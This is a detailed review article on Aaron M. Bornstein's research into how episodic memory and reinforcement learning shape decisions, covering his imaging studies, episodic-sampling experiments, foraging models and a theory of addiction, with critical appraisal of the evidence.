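# Aaron M. Bornstein: research on memory and decision-making, and writing on opaque machine learning

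## Education, doctoral training and academic posts

Aaron M. Bornstein is a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine. He studies how people's choices are shaped by episodic memory, the memory of a particular event, including when and where it happened. His page at Irvine's Center for the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory describes a model that treats decisions made from memory as "samples" of what a choice might bring. Memory researchers read his work for that model and the experiments behind it. He has also reached other readers through two essays for the magazine Nautilus, on why neural networks are hard to understand (2016) and on bias in algorithms (2017). His research also borrows from computer science, and much of it fits people's behaviour with reinforcement learning, a family of mathematical models of how reward teaches a person, an animal or a program which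 actions pay off.

Bornstein's first degree, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was in mathematics with an emphasis in economics, according to UC Irvine's *New faculty feature* (2019). Before his doctoral work, he published twice on brain imaging, once on diagnosis and once on memory.

### Two early papers

The earlier paper, *Neural Networks and Classification & Regression Trees* (Floares, Jakary and colleagues, 2006), used machine learning to distinguish 23 women with major depression from 25 without it by their brain measurements. Bornstein was the third of four authors. Magnetic resonance imaging gave the volumes of brain regions, and a related technique, spectroscopy, gave the levels of certain chemicals in them. Previous studies of this kind had produced contradictory findings, which the team suspected were partly due to small samples and conventional statistics. They used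 neural networks, which are programs of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned from data, and decision trees, which sort cases by a series of splits on single measurements. Some of the networks and two of the trees classified every woman correctly. One of those trees relied on the volume of subregions of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe on which memory for events depends. Perfect accuracy on 48 people by some of the models tried is weak evidence that those models would classify new patients correctly.

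Bornstein was at Stanford by the time of the second paper, *High-resolution fMRI of Content-sensitive Subsequent Memory Responses in Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Preston, Bornstein and colleagues, 2010). It examined which parts of the hippocampus and surrounding cortex are active when a person forms a lasting memory. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, at a resolution fine enough to distinguish subregions of the hippocampus. They scanned 26 volunteers and analysed data from 20. In the scanner, each person saw 200 new faces and 200 new scenes while watching for two target pictures, with no instruction to memorise anything. In recognition tests outside the scanner, participants then rated how sure they were that they had seen each picture before. This let the researchers compare brain activity for pictures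 that a person later recognised with activity for pictures the person forgot.

Parahippocampal cortex, at the back of the region, showed this memory effect only for scenes, while perirhinal cortex, further forward, showed it for both faces and scenes. Preston and colleagues also found that activity during first viewing in the subiculum, the main output structure of the hippocampus, tracked later memory for both faces and scenes. This result was less expected because earlier imaging work had suggested that the subiculum helps retrieve memories but not form them.

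### The doctorate and the problem of planning

Bornstein took his PhD at New York University, in the psychology department's Program in Cognition and Perception. His main collaborator there was Nathaniel Daw. Daw had written his doctorate on computational models of the dopamine system and, according to Growing Up in Science's *Nathaniel Daw* (2016), joined the university in 2007. In 2011 the two wrote a review on the striatum, a group of structures deep in the forebrain that plays a large part in learning from reward. They then wrote the two experimental papers described below.

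Both papers start from the standard reinforcement learning account of choice, here called incremental learning. On this account a person keeps a running average of what each option has paid and updates it after every outcome:

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives and the one they expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error is added to the estimate. If a diner with a learning rate of 0.1 rates a restaurant at 5 and then eats a meal worth 8, the error is 3 and the new rating is 5.3. An outcome from *k* updates ago has a weight of α(1 − α)ᵏ in the average, so the influence of past outcomes fades faster when the learning rate is higher. The model keeps no other record of individual meals.

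Much of the support for the account comes from neuroscience. In the introduction to *Of goals and habits*, an experiment that compared the decisions of younger and older adults, Eppinger and colleagues (2013) explain that recordings in animals and imaging in people tie reward prediction errors to brief changes in dopamine activity in the midbrain and the ventral striatum. This kind of learning is robust and takes little computation, but it adapts poorly when circumstances change. It also can't guide a person who has never tried the option at hand. Bornstein (2011) set out to address this gap in *Computational Mechanisms of Goal-Directed Control*, the summary of his predoctoral research grant from the National Institutes of Health. He pointed out that people walk into restaurants they have never entered, using things they learned when no reward was at stake. In this second way of choosing,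 called model-based planning, a person works out consequences from a mental model of how situations lead to one another. Bornstein wanted to know where the brain learns such a model and how it uses the model to make a choice. The hippocampus was the obvious candidate for where the model is learned, though its role in decisions about reward was unclear.

### Two learning rates in one task

The first step was to measure how people learn a mental model without any reward. In *Dissociating Hippocampal and Striatal Contributions to Sequential Prediction Learning*, Bornstein and Daw (2012) showed participants a series of pictures and had them press the key that belonged to each. Which picture came next depended, with fixed odds, on the current one. The researchers did not tell participants about these odds, but people who learn them press faster for a picture they expect, so the researchers could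 use reaction times to track learning from trial to trial.

A mixture of two incremental learning processes, one with a low learning rate and one with a high rate, accounted for the reaction times, which a single process could not. In the fMRI data, activity in the front part of the hippocampus followed the uncertainty of the slow process, and activity in the caudate, a part of the striatum, followed that of the fast one. Two brain systems therefore appeared to be learning the same sequence at once, at different speeds.

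Bornstein and Daw (2013), in *Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions for Rewards*, then asked which of the two systems people use when money is at stake. They kept the picture task, with four photographs (a body, a face, a house and a household object), and abruptly changed the odds of which picture would come next at three points in the session. This time participants knew that there were such odds and that they would shift, but not what they were or when they would change. The sequence was interrupted by 60 choice rounds. In each, the participant learned that one picture would pay between $1 and $5 every time it appeared over the next few trials, and then chose which of two other pictures to restart the sequence from. Past earnings were of little help because the target kept changing, so to do well participants needed to know which picture tended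 to follow which.

Bornstein and Daw tested 24 people and excluded seven: three who showed no sign of learning the sequence, two who moved too much in the scanner, one because of an operator's error and one who had misunderstood the instructions. Among the rest, reaction times fell by 0.44 milliseconds for each percentage point of probability, so people responded about 22 milliseconds faster to a picture with a 70% chance of coming next than to one with a 20% chance. The effect was small but statistically significant in all 17 participants. The two-process model again outperformed a single-process model for each of them. The average learning rates were 0.007 for the slow process, which carried 77% of the weight, and 0.65 for the fast one. The last two observations make up almost nine tenths of the fast process's estimate, while an observation in the slow process takes about a hundred further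 updates to lose half its weight.

For choices, by contrast, a single learning rate explained the data better than two did, again in all 17 people. That rate averaged 0.10, which is far from the fast rate and not statistically distinguishable from the slow one. Bornstein and Daw concluded that people planned using only what the slow process had learned.

They estimated which learning rate best explained the brain activity in each region. In the picture sequence, they looked for activity that rose with uncertainty about the next picture, which is highest when all four are equally likely. In the choice rounds, they looked for activity that rose with decision difficulty and, once the outcome appeared, activity that followed the reward prediction error. To check whether people were calling particular pictures to mind, they used two patches of visual cortex, one that responds more to faces and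 one that responds more to houses.

| | Picture sequence | Choice rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.007 (slow) and 0.65 (fast) | 0.10 |
| Hippocampus | 0.099 | 0.018 |
| Caudate | 0.507 | – |
| Nucleus accumbens (ventral striatum) | – | 0.019 |
| Face-preferring visual cortex | 0.04 | 0.063 |
| House-preferring visual cortex | 0.12 | 0.085 |

Only the caudate sits near the fast rate. All the other regions lie toward the slow end, including the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where one would expect to find signs of simple reward learning. Its prediction errors depended on knowledge of the picture sequence, which a learner who tracked only past winnings would not have. In these data, therefore, the striatum cannot simply be equated with habit and the hippocampus with planning, and evidence for this had already begun to appear in other studies.

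The contrast with the fast process is the solid part of the finding, while the hippocampal part is less certain. The peak of activity during choices lay two millimetres from the peak during the picture sequence, which favours a shared process, but the choice result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.064). Two of the estimates, for the hippocampus and for house-preferring cortex during the sequence, differed significantly from the slow rate they should have matched. Bornstein and Daw attributed this to their estimation method, which pulls values toward the midpoint between the two rates. They also acknowledged that failing to find a difference between two learning rates does not show that they are the same. This matters for the central comparison because 0.10 is about fourteen times 0.007 and the test included only 17 people.

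There was also an awkward result in the visual cortex, where the face region was less active when a face was likely. It should have been more active if people were bringing the expected picture to mind. Bornstein and Daw suggested that people retrieve memories of what had followed in the past, one by one, until they have enough evidence, and that they can stop early when one picture is likely, which leaves less total activity for the scanner to detect. This explanation fits the higher activity they saw for difficult decisions, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

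Brain imaging of this sort can show that a region is active during a decision, but not that the decision depends on it. Bornstein and Daw acknowledged this and called for methods that test cause. One such method is to study people with damaged memory. Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) combined fMRI with research on amnesia and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*.

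The hippocampus is best known for storing an event after a single exposure, so it is puzzling that it should be the slow learner. Bornstein and Daw answered that flexible planning depends on what a person has learned, a map of what leads to what, and not on how fast the person learned it. A low learning rate lets the planner draw on experiences from further back. The later review *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (July 2026) offers an anatomical answer as well. It sets out a model with two pathways inside the hippocampus, in which the one with the slower learning rate picks up regularities across many experiences. If this model is right, the hippocampus can both store single events and learn slowly from many.

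Bornstein later developed another idea from the 2013 paper. In his and Daw's model, a person turns learned odds into choices by mentally drawing a few possible next pictures for each option and comparing the results. The model fitted best with between four and five draws. A conventional formula without draws fitted the choices about as well, but they preferred sampling because it describes a process that one could look for in the brain. The data could hardly have shown which account was right, because if a person recalls past events at random, with recent ones more likely in the proportions α(1 − α)ᵏ, the average over many recalls equals the running average of incremental learning. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to interfere with which event a person remembers, as Bornstein did in experiments published in 2017.

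### Princeton and Irvine

By December 2013, when the second paper appeared, Bornstein had moved to the Princeton Neuroscience Institute as a postdoctoral fellow. He stayed until he went to Irvine, and the 2017 experiments and the Nautilus essays date from this period. Daw moved to Princeton in 2015.

Bornstein joined Irvine's Department of Cognitive Sciences as an assistant professor in the winter of 2019. He still held that rank in April 2024, when the Center for the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory named him its Exceptional Mentor. The centre gives the award each year to a fellow who has worked deliberately to train younger scientists or has improved the climate in which they train, according to UC Irvine's *Bornstein named Center for the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory Exceptional Mentor* (2024). He has since become an associate professor.

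His research group, the CCN Lab, studies how behaviour adapts to experience and context over different timescales and across the lifespan. Its projects include grant-funded work on planning in older adults. He is also affiliated with Irvine's Center for Theoretical Behavioral Sciences. On the lab's page, he says his professional aim is to contribute to "the critical examination of concepts of psychological and biological normativity", that is, the standards by which scientists call a mind or a brain normal.

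## How memories of single events guide choices

Bornstein's main theory, episodic sampling, is an alternative to the running average. In this theory, people making a choice recall one or a few past occasions when they chose an option, and estimate its value from what happened then. For example, a diner could recall the one past meal that most resembles tonight's plans.

### Averaging and sampling

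Incremental learning adjusts a stored value by a fraction α, the learning rate, of each prediction error. Episodic sampling needs no stored value. The person draws a past outcome of each option at random, with recent outcomes more likely to come up. If *k* = 1 stands for the last time the person chose that option, *k* = 2 for the time before, and so on, then

P(recalling outcome k) = α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹

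Because these probabilities match the weights in the running average, the two models make different predictions only when the person draws few memories.

Suppose α is 0.5, the starting value is 0, and a slot machine's outcomes from newest to oldest are $0, $0, $10, and $0 on every earlier play. The $10 has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the machine's running average is $1.25. A second machine has paid $1 on every play, for long enough that its starting value no longer matters. A chooser who compares the averages always picks the first machine. A chooser who instead recalls one outcome from each machine picks the first only when they recall the $10, which happens 12.5% of the time. Averaging two recalled outcomes per machine would raise that to about 23%.

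The example shows two general differences between keeping a running average and sampling from memory. An old reward has almost no effect on a running average, but it can occasionally determine a choice made by sampling. An incremental learner also treats a steady machine and an erratic one the same if their averages are equal, while a sampler treats them differently.

Real choices are noisier than this, so researchers turn values into choice probabilities:

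P(choosing a) ∝ exp(β × V(a) + βc × I(a))

Here β sets how closely choices follow value, *I(a)* is 1 for the option the person chose last time and 0 for the others, and βc measures any tendency to repeat or switch regardless of reward. The value *V(a)* is the running average in incremental learning and the recalled outcome in episodic sampling. Because the researchers can't observe which outcome a person recalled, they calculate the choice probability for every possible combination of memories and average the results, weighting each combination by how likely it is.

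### Four slot machines

In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* (2017), Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues first compared the models on data that Daw and others had gathered years earlier for a different purpose. Twenty people had each made 300 choices among four virtual slot machines that paid 0 to 100 points, and each machine's average payoff drifted during the session. Both models had the same three adjustable parameters, so neither had an advantage in flexibility.

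Sampling with one memory per machine fitted the choices better in all 20 people, and drawing more memories did not improve the fit. In the 14 people with brain scans, sampling also better explained activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex related to the value of the chosen machine, and activity in the nucleus accumbens related to reward prediction errors.

The result is consistent across people, but it is poor evidence about distant memories, because at the average fitted α of 0.73, about 93% of draws fall on a machine's last two outcomes. The comparison also included only two models, so the favored one could still be wrong.

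A much larger data set from the same kind of task strengthens the case against the running average but does not show what should replace it. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, analysed the choices of 862 people among four options with drifting rewards. They fitted each model to some of the participants and tested it on others. Their best conventional incremental model predicted 60.6% of choices, against 25% by chance. When they let neural networks learn the update rules from the data, but still restricted the model to one running value per option and a simple record of the last action, accuracy rose only to 60.8%. A recurrent neural network, which can carry forward a much richer record of past trials, reached 68.3%. The incremental models therefore fell short because they retained too little of the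 past, and a better formula for updating a single number would not have closed the gap. Eckstein and colleagues did not test whether the missing record consists of single episodes.

### Reminders of a single choice

To test that, Bornstein needed some control over what people remembered. In the second 2017 experiment, participants made 130 choices between a blue and a red slot machine, which paid out "tickets" worth plus or minus $5. Each machine's chance of paying a winning ticket drifted between 30% and 70%. Every ticket carried a photograph of an everyday object that appeared on no other trial, so it could later serve as a memory probe for that one choice.

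The researchers inserted 32 probes between choices. In each, participants saw a photograph and said whether they had seen it before; 26 of the photographs were old and six were new. The old ones came from an average of 39 trials back, or about 20 choices back on the same machine if a person had chosen the two machines about equally often. At the fitted α of 0.54, the probability of recalling a trial that far back is below one in a million. Under incremental learning, such a reminder should have no effect, because it brings no new reward from either machine and the running average contains no separate record of the old trial.

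A reminder of a win made people more likely to choose the machine that had produced it, and a reminder of a loss made them less likely to (p = 0.0009). The effect was about as large as that of a reward received two or three trials earlier. The researchers analysed 21 of the 30 participants, excluding the others mostly for choosing the same machine almost every time. A sampling model with one extra parameter, for the chance that the reminded trial supplies the recalled outcome, fitted better than incremental learning in 19 of the 21, even after a penalty for that parameter.

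This experiment is the most direct evidence for the theory, but its participants had unusual reasons to memorise the tickets. They knew that a memory test would follow and that a winning ticket would pay nothing if they forgot its machine or its value. In the instructions, Bornstein and colleagues suggested imagining each ticket in one of four pockets, left or right for the machine and front or back for the value. The experiment shows that one old memory can sway a choice, but the researchers had to rely on the four-machine data, from participants who hadn't been asked to remember anything, to claim that people ordinarily choose this way.

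It is also unclear how a memory influences choices. A recalled reward might feed into the running average as if the person had just received it again, in which case the two systems would work together. The team also fitted models that combined the systems this way, but the results were inconclusive.

### The casino rooms

A memory of an event includes the place where it happened, and recalling that place makes other events there easier to recall. Memory researchers call this context reinstatement. If people choose by sampling memories of single events, a reminder of one meal on a certain street might bring back other meals there, and those would influence the choice too.

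Bornstein and Kenneth Norman, a memory researcher at Princeton, tested this with a virtual casino in *Reinstated episodic context guides sampling-based decisions for reward* (2017). Participants chose repeatedly among three card decks that paid $10 or nothing. They made their first 180 choices in six rooms, 30 in each, and each room had a different outdoor scene in the background. Every choice also revealed a picture of a different object. Participants then moved to a seventh room with no scene, where they made 120 more choices interspersed with 60 memory probes. Fifty of the probes showed old objects, which participants had last seen more than 170 trials earlier on average.

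The design separates the outcome of a reminded trial from the overall payoffs in its room. After the tenth choice in each room, the researchers reshuffled the payoff probabilities so that a different deck became the best. All the old probes came from the first ten choices, so a probe might remind a participant of a win on the blue deck in a room where green had paid best overall.

To measure what a room as a whole would recommend, Bornstein and Norman gave each deck a score:

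context reward = (rewarded choices − unrewarded choices) ÷ all choices of that deck in the room

A deck that paid on 13 of 18 choices scores (13 − 5) ÷ 18 = 0.44, and one that paid on 7 of 12 scores 0.17. They then estimated how much this score influenced the choice after a probe, separately from the effects of the reward on the reminded trial and the rewards of the last three choices.

In the first experiment, with 20 people, both the trial they were reminded of and the room where it took place affected their choices. The room had the larger effect, comparable to that of a reward received one or two trials earlier. In a second experiment, 32 people did the same task in an fMRI scanner, and the room again affected their choices.

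The researchers also used the scanner to detect context reinstatement. They trained a program on pictures from outside the experiment to recognise the activity that outdoor scenes produce in parahippocampal cortex. Neither the seventh room nor the probes contained scenes, so scene-like activity after a probe suggested that the person was recalling one of the earlier rooms. The stronger this activity was, the more the room's rewards influenced the next choice (p = 0.001), while the influence of recent rewards and of the reminded trial did not change reliably with it. The activity also resembled the correct room's pattern more than the patterns of the other five. The resemblance was weak, with an average correlation of 0.04 against almost zero, but it was consistent across people. Bornstein and Norman predicted choices slightly better when they weighted each room's score by how strongly its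 pattern had returned than when they assumed that every probe brought back the correct room.

### The fading effect of the reminded trial

In the second casino experiment, however, the reward on the reminded trial no longer had a detectable effect. The effect was weak again in a two-day version of the task with 106 people aged 8 to 25, which Bornstein and two researchers at New York University published in July 2026. Participants played pirate captains who sent one of three crew members to rob passing ships at six islands, and the memory probes came the next day.

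| Experiment | People | Average age of reminded trial | Effect of its reward | Effect of its context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two machines, Bornstein and colleagues | 21 | 39 trials | p = 0.0009 | not measured |
| Casino 1, Bornstein and Norman | 20 | 173 trials | p = 0.04 | p = 0.002 |
| Casino 2, Bornstein and Norman | 32 | 176 trials | p = 0.63 | p = 0.019 |
| Pirate islands, 2026 | 106 | one day | p = 0.083 | p = 0.003 |

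Bornstein and Norman proposed that the effect was missing because people recall several memories before they choose. The probe would first bring back its own trial, but the next few memories would come from the same room, where a different deck usually paid best, and would outweigh the first. In simulations of this process, recalling more memories increased the room's influence relative to that of the reminded trial. When the simulated reminders were less reliable, both influences shrank. The single trial's almost disappeared, but the room's remained.

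The explanation is coherent, but the researchers ran these simulations after seeing the result. It is also in tension with the four-machine data, which a model that draws one memory fitted as well as models that draw more. People may well draw different numbers of memories in different tasks. But unless researchers can determine that number from something other than the choices, the theory is compatible with both the presence and the absence of the single-trial effect.

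In the pirate task, participants tended to repeat the choice they had made on the reminded trial (p = 0.036), whether or not that choice had been rewarded. The researchers took this as evidence that single episodes guide choices even in 8-year-olds. Episodic sampling as a theory of value, however, predicts that people will avoid an option after recalling a failure. This result therefore supports only the broader claim that old episodes influence behaviour.

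The context effect, by contrast, grew with age and was evident only in the older participants. One possible reason is memory precision, or how well a person tells a remembered item from a very similar new one. Sixty-seven participants later took a test in which they sorted pictures into old, similar and new. Those with greater precision were more influenced by the island they had been reminded of, and precision statistically accounted for part of the link between age and that influence (p = 0.048). The researchers suggested that a more detailed memory offers more cues for recalling related events. The evidence that precision helps explain the age difference is thin, since the p-value is borderline and the study compared people of different ages at one time instead of following them as they grew up.

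Participants also correctly named the island where they had seen an object only 18% of the time, barely above the 17% expected from guessing among six. In the first casino experiment, the figure was 46%, with the same chance level. The researchers concluded that context can guide a choice even when the person can't report it. That is possible, but it makes the pirate result harder to interpret as a chain of recalled episodes.

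### One stored value per context

A simpler account could explain the context effect without a chain of episodes. Perhaps people keep a separate running average for each room, and a reminder brings back the room along with its stored values. The scanner results also fit this account, because a person would still have to recall the room before using its values.

Bornstein and Norman tested the idea with three incremental models of the choices in the first six rooms. The best model started afresh in each new room, as the rival account requires. They then checked whether the final value it gave each deck in each room predicted choices after a probe. In the first experiment, these values predicted choices in the wrong direction, and the second experiment showed a trend in that same direction. Adding the values to the analysis did not change the effect of the original context score. The pirate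 study repeated this comparison, and the context score again predicted choices better than the values from an incremental model.

These analyses count only against a stored value that gives more weight to recent outcomes. The fitted learning rates in the casino experiments were about 0.5, so a deck's final value mostly reflected its last few outcomes in the room. The context score weights every outcome in the room equally. The comparison therefore could not distinguish someone who recalled many individual episodes from someone who stored a plain average for each deck in each room, because those averages are exactly what the context score measures.

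A further test in the pirate study showed that the reminded trial's own choice and reward had stronger effects when the trial came earlier in the visit to the island. This timing should not matter if a probe merely retrieves a stored value for the island. The result is a problem for the view that people store only context values, but less of one for a mixed account in which people store a value for the island and also remember some individual trials.

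Bornstein and Norman considered another explanation, in which the person makes the connection during learning. When a deck pays out late in a room, the person might recall an object from earlier in that room and link the new reward to it. They thought this unlikely because each scene was linked to dozens of objects, so any particular one was unlikely to come to mind. It would be even less likely for these indirect links to have a stronger effect than the direct link between an object and its own trial.

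### When people rely on episodes

Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy (2022), in *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory*, proposed that people turn to memories of single events when their running averages are unreliable. Their evidence is only partly independent of Bornstein's, because Daw and Daphna Shohamy were also his co-authors on the reminder paper. But they used a different task and large samples, with 254 people and then 223 in a replication.

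Participants chose between cards from two decks. At any time one deck was "lucky", paying 63 cents on average while the other paid 37. The lucky deck changed every 10 trials on average in one condition and every 20 in the other. Each card also showed an object. If a participant chose the card, its object could return once, 9 to 30 trials later, and would then pay the same amount. Participants could therefore choose well by using the decks' recent payoffs or their memory of an object. Trials were revealing when these favored different cards, such as when an object that had paid well appeared on the unlucky deck.

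On those trials, people followed the object more often when the decks changed frequently. They also followed it more often when, according to a model of their learning, they were very uncertain about the decks, as they were just after a change. Choices that followed the object took longer, which fits the idea that recalling an episode is slower than looking up a stored value. Unlike the reminders in Bornstein's experiments, the objects here were useful, and participants knew it. The study therefore shows when people choose to use episodes, but not that episodes affect choices to which they are irrelevant.

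Uncertainty about the future has a similar effect. In *Episodic memory facilitates flexible decision-making via access to detailed events*, Nicholas and Mattar (2026) ran five experiments with 535 people in total. In the basic task, participants saw six items, each with a reward or a penalty, and later accepted or refused offers such as "red" or "animal". An offer was worth the sum of the items that matched it. If the only red items were worth +3 and −4, accepting "red" would lose a point. Participants could keep a running total for each colour and category as the items appeared, or remember the items and add up the matching ones when the offer came.

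In one experiment, participants learned whether the offers would concern colour or category either at the start of a round or only after seeing the items. When they learned late, they took longer to decide in rounds where they remembered more items, and the rewards they remembered predicted their choices better than the actual rewards did. Both effects suggest that they were drawing on individual memories. With advance notice, these effects largely disappeared and accuracy was eight to nine percentage points higher, as one would expect if people had worked out the totals beforehand. Decision times rose with the total number of items people remembered, but not consistently with the number that matched the offer, so people seem to have searched their memories broadly instead of retrieving only what they needed.

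Advance notice did not worsen people's memory of individual items. Another experiment ended with a surprise round of offers that some participants had been led to think they could ignore. Their accuracy on those offers was 57%, compared with 78% on the offers they expected, but it was about the same as in earlier rounds without advance notice. Nicholas and Mattar concluded that people keep storing episodes even when they have a quicker way to choose, and use them to answer unexpected questions.

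## Later research on foraging, perception, addiction and ageing

### When to leave a shrinking source of reward

A person in unfamiliar surroundings may not know how many kinds of situation they will meet, or which kind they are in. Bornstein and his doctoral student Nora Harhen studied this problem through foraging, in which a person or animal collects from a shrinking source of reward and must decide when to leave it for a new one.

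Ecologists judge such decisions by the marginal value theorem. Under this rule, a forager should leave once the next return would be smaller than what the same amount of time earns on average across the whole environment. In the game that Harhen and Bornstein (2023), in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning*, gave their participants, players mined planets for gems, and each dig yielded only a fraction of the one before. The rule compares two quantities:

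value of staying = gems from the last dig × fraction expected to remain

value of leaving = (total gems so far ÷ total time so far) × duration of one dig

A player who has collected 1,400 gems in 200 seconds has earned 7 a second, so a 3.5-second dig is worthwhile only if it will yield more than 24.5 gems. Suppose the last dig yielded 60 gems. If each dig on that planet yields half as much as the one before, the player can expect 30 gems from the next dig and should stay. If each dig yields only a fifth as much, the player can expect 12 and should leave.

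People and other animals stay longer in richer places, as the theorem predicts, but they tend to stay too long everywhere, which researchers call overharvesting. Earlier explanations, such as reluctance to abandon an investment and impatience for the reward at hand, assumed that the forager already knew how the environment worked. Harhen and Bornstein dropped that assumption and argued that a forager who is still learning about the environment may have good reason to stay.

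Their model combines structure learning with a rule for planning under uncertainty. Structure learning here means working out how many types of planet there are and which type the current one is. Before digging, the player expects the planet to belong to a familiar type *k*, or to a new type, with these probabilities:

P(type k) = nₖ ÷ (N + α)

P(new type) = α ÷ (N + α)

*N* is the number of planets visited so far, *nₖ* is the number the player has assigned to type *k*, and α (here not a learning rate) sets how readily the player assumes a new type. With α = 1, a player who has sorted nine planets into groups of six and three gives the next planet a 60% chance of belonging to the larger group, 30% to the smaller group and 10% to a new type. With α = 0, the player treats all planets as one type, so they expect rich planets to run out faster than they do, and poor planets to run out more slowly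 than they do. The yields from digging then shift the odds toward the types that predict them best.

The planning rule lowers the value of leaving when the player is unsure of the planet's type. The benefits of leaving come only after a journey, and a player whose knowledge of the environment is unreliable has less reason to trust a forecast of them. The model therefore multiplies the value of leaving by a factor between 0 and 1 that can shrink as uncertainty grows. In the example, a factor of 0.8 would lower the value of leaving from 24.5 gems to 19.6, so the player would stay longer.

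Harhen and Bornstein tested the model on 116 adults who played online for half an hour. Depending on its type, a planet kept an average of 20%, 50% or 80% of its yield from one dig to the next, and a new planet was of the same type as the last one 80% of the time. Players had to discover this for themselves. They overharvested on poor and middling planets but not detectably on rich ones, and they moved closer to the theorem's optimum with experience. After the planet type changed, they took longer to make their next decision (p = 0.009) and, on poor and middling planets, stayed longer (p < 0.0001). The model predicted the length of people's stays better than two other models that learned from reward without sorting planets into types, and it was the best of the three for 64% of participants. The study is also a chapter of Harhen's dissertation, *Rational structure inference in learning and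 across development* (2024).

This comparison favours the model as a whole, but it can't show that both parts are necessary, because neither rival combined structure learning with a fixed discount on the future. The researchers also excluded 60 of their 176 recruits, including 36 who had stayed on planets for unusually long or short times on average, which is the behaviour the model was meant to explain.

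The longer stays after a change of planet type may also have a simpler cause. A player who expects a poor planet to resemble the rich one before it will stay too long, even without discounting the future. The same expectation should make players leave a rich planet too early after a poor one. Consistent with this, the effect was weaker when the analysis included rich planets (p = 0.065).

Impatience may also explain some overharvesting. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) found that rats had similar preferences for sooner rewards when foraging and when choosing between a small reward soon and a larger one later. One model of how animals discount delayed rewards accounted for both. A fixed level of impatience does not by itself explain why people overstay less with experience, but it could contribute alongside uncertainty.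 *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* argues that overharvesting probably has several causes, since a forager also has to weigh dangers, effort and the chance to learn.

Harhen and Bornstein's players do only limited model-based planning. They use a mental model of planet types to predict the result of the next dig, but they still judge the value of leaving from a running tally of past rewards. Zalabak and colleagues (2026) argue that this way of valuing leaving, which comes from the marginal value theorem, does not allow for planning. *Model based planning in structured foraging environments* introduces their task to measure how far ahead people look when deciding whether to leave.

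### Foraging from childhood to adulthood

In *Structure Inference in Complex Environments Improves From Childhood to Adulthood*, Harhen, Budiono and colleagues (2026) gave a shorter version of the game to 252 people aged 8 to 25. Children left rich planets earlier than adults did, which was closer to the optimal time given by the theorem, although they did not seem to understand the environment better. A player who treats all planets as alike expects rich ones to run out sooner than they do, and this error offsets the usual tendency to stay too long.

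The researchers compared a model that treats all planets as one type with a model that can distinguish several types. The single-type model was probably the best fit for more of the children (probability 0.83), and the other model for more of the adults (0.88). Neither was clearly the more common best fit among adolescents. Yet children slowed down about as much as adults did after the type of planet changed, so they had apparently noticed differences that their choices did not reflect. They may have been unable to use this knowledge, or had no reason to, because the researchers had designed the planets so that treating them as one type or as several earned about the same.

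Participants of all ages stayed longer after a change of type. This time the effect was clear across all planets together (p < 0.001), which is harder to explain by mistaken expectations alone. The new model also allowed for some randomness in choices, whereas the 2023 version always chose the option with the higher value. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* supports adding randomness, because it found that leaving times vary as expected if decisions are partly random.

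The trend with age is firmer than the conclusion about children. In her dissertation, Harhen had analysed the same 252 people with α set to 1 for the several-type model, instead of the 0.2 used in 2026. With α at 1, that model was the best fit for the largest share of participants in every age group, including children, though its advantage was greatest among adults. The game was too short to estimate each person's α reliably, so the researchers could compare only fixed values, and the conclusion about children appears to depend on such modelling choices.

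### Recall and perception

Memory might also influence decisions about what a person is seeing. Researchers usually describe these decisions as evidence accumulation, in which noisy signals add up until their total reaches a threshold and triggers a response. Someone watching a flickering, grainy picture might get slight evidence for a face from one glimpse and for a house from the next. In the simplest form of the standard model, the drift-diffusion model, *v* is the average strength of the evidence, *z* is the distance from the starting point to either threshold, and the noise has a fixed size of 1:

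P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2vz))

average decision time = (z ÷ v) × tanh(vz)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as *vz* grows. With *v* = 1, doubling *z* from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 88% to 98% but makes the average decision take about two and a half times as long.

In *Mixing memory and desire* (2021), Wang, Feng and Bornstein proposed that recalled events can serve as evidence when people make a decision, each one moving a running total toward one option. Episodic sampling would then take place over time, so anything that makes a memory quicker to retrieve should give it more influence.

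Bornstein, Aly and colleagues (2023), in *Associative memory retrieval modulates upcoming perceptual decisions*, tested whether such recall feeds into perception. Participants learned which pictures went together. Later, a cue reminded them of a pairing, which suggested which picture was likely to appear in a noisy stream of images. The researchers independently varied how reliable the cue was and how clear the stream was, and participants used both, weighting each by its reliability.

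In the model that fitted best, evidence from memory set the starting conditions of the visual decision afresh on each trial, rather than adding a constant bias toward the likelier picture. Brain scans also suggested this, since people's responses to the picture varied with what they had recalled before it appeared and how faithfully. The researchers measured this recall but did not control it, so a moment of better attention could have improved both the recall and the response. The cues were also useful for predicting the picture. The experiment therefore supports a role for memory in forming useful expectations, but is weaker evidence that irrelevant memories alter what people see.

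### Memories of early drug use

In *Chasing the first high* (2020), Bornstein and Hanna Pickard, a philosopher then at Johns Hopkins University, applied episodic sampling to addiction. Their theoretical article addresses why people keep taking a drug as its pleasures fade and its harms mount, and why they return to it after giving it up. Both are hard to explain by incremental learning.

Suppose a person values a drug at 10 after the first use, and every later use is worth −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the running average falls below zero by the 23rd later use, and the person should stop. Relapse is even harder to explain, because someone who has been through withdrawal and months of abstinence has had no recent reward from the drug to restore its value.

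Bornstein and Pickard proposed that people in both situations sample single memories, and are more likely to recall occasions that closely resemble the present one. A bar or a mood can bring back the memory of a vivid early high, even if the person isn't aware of it, and that memory may outweigh dozens of later, worse experiences.

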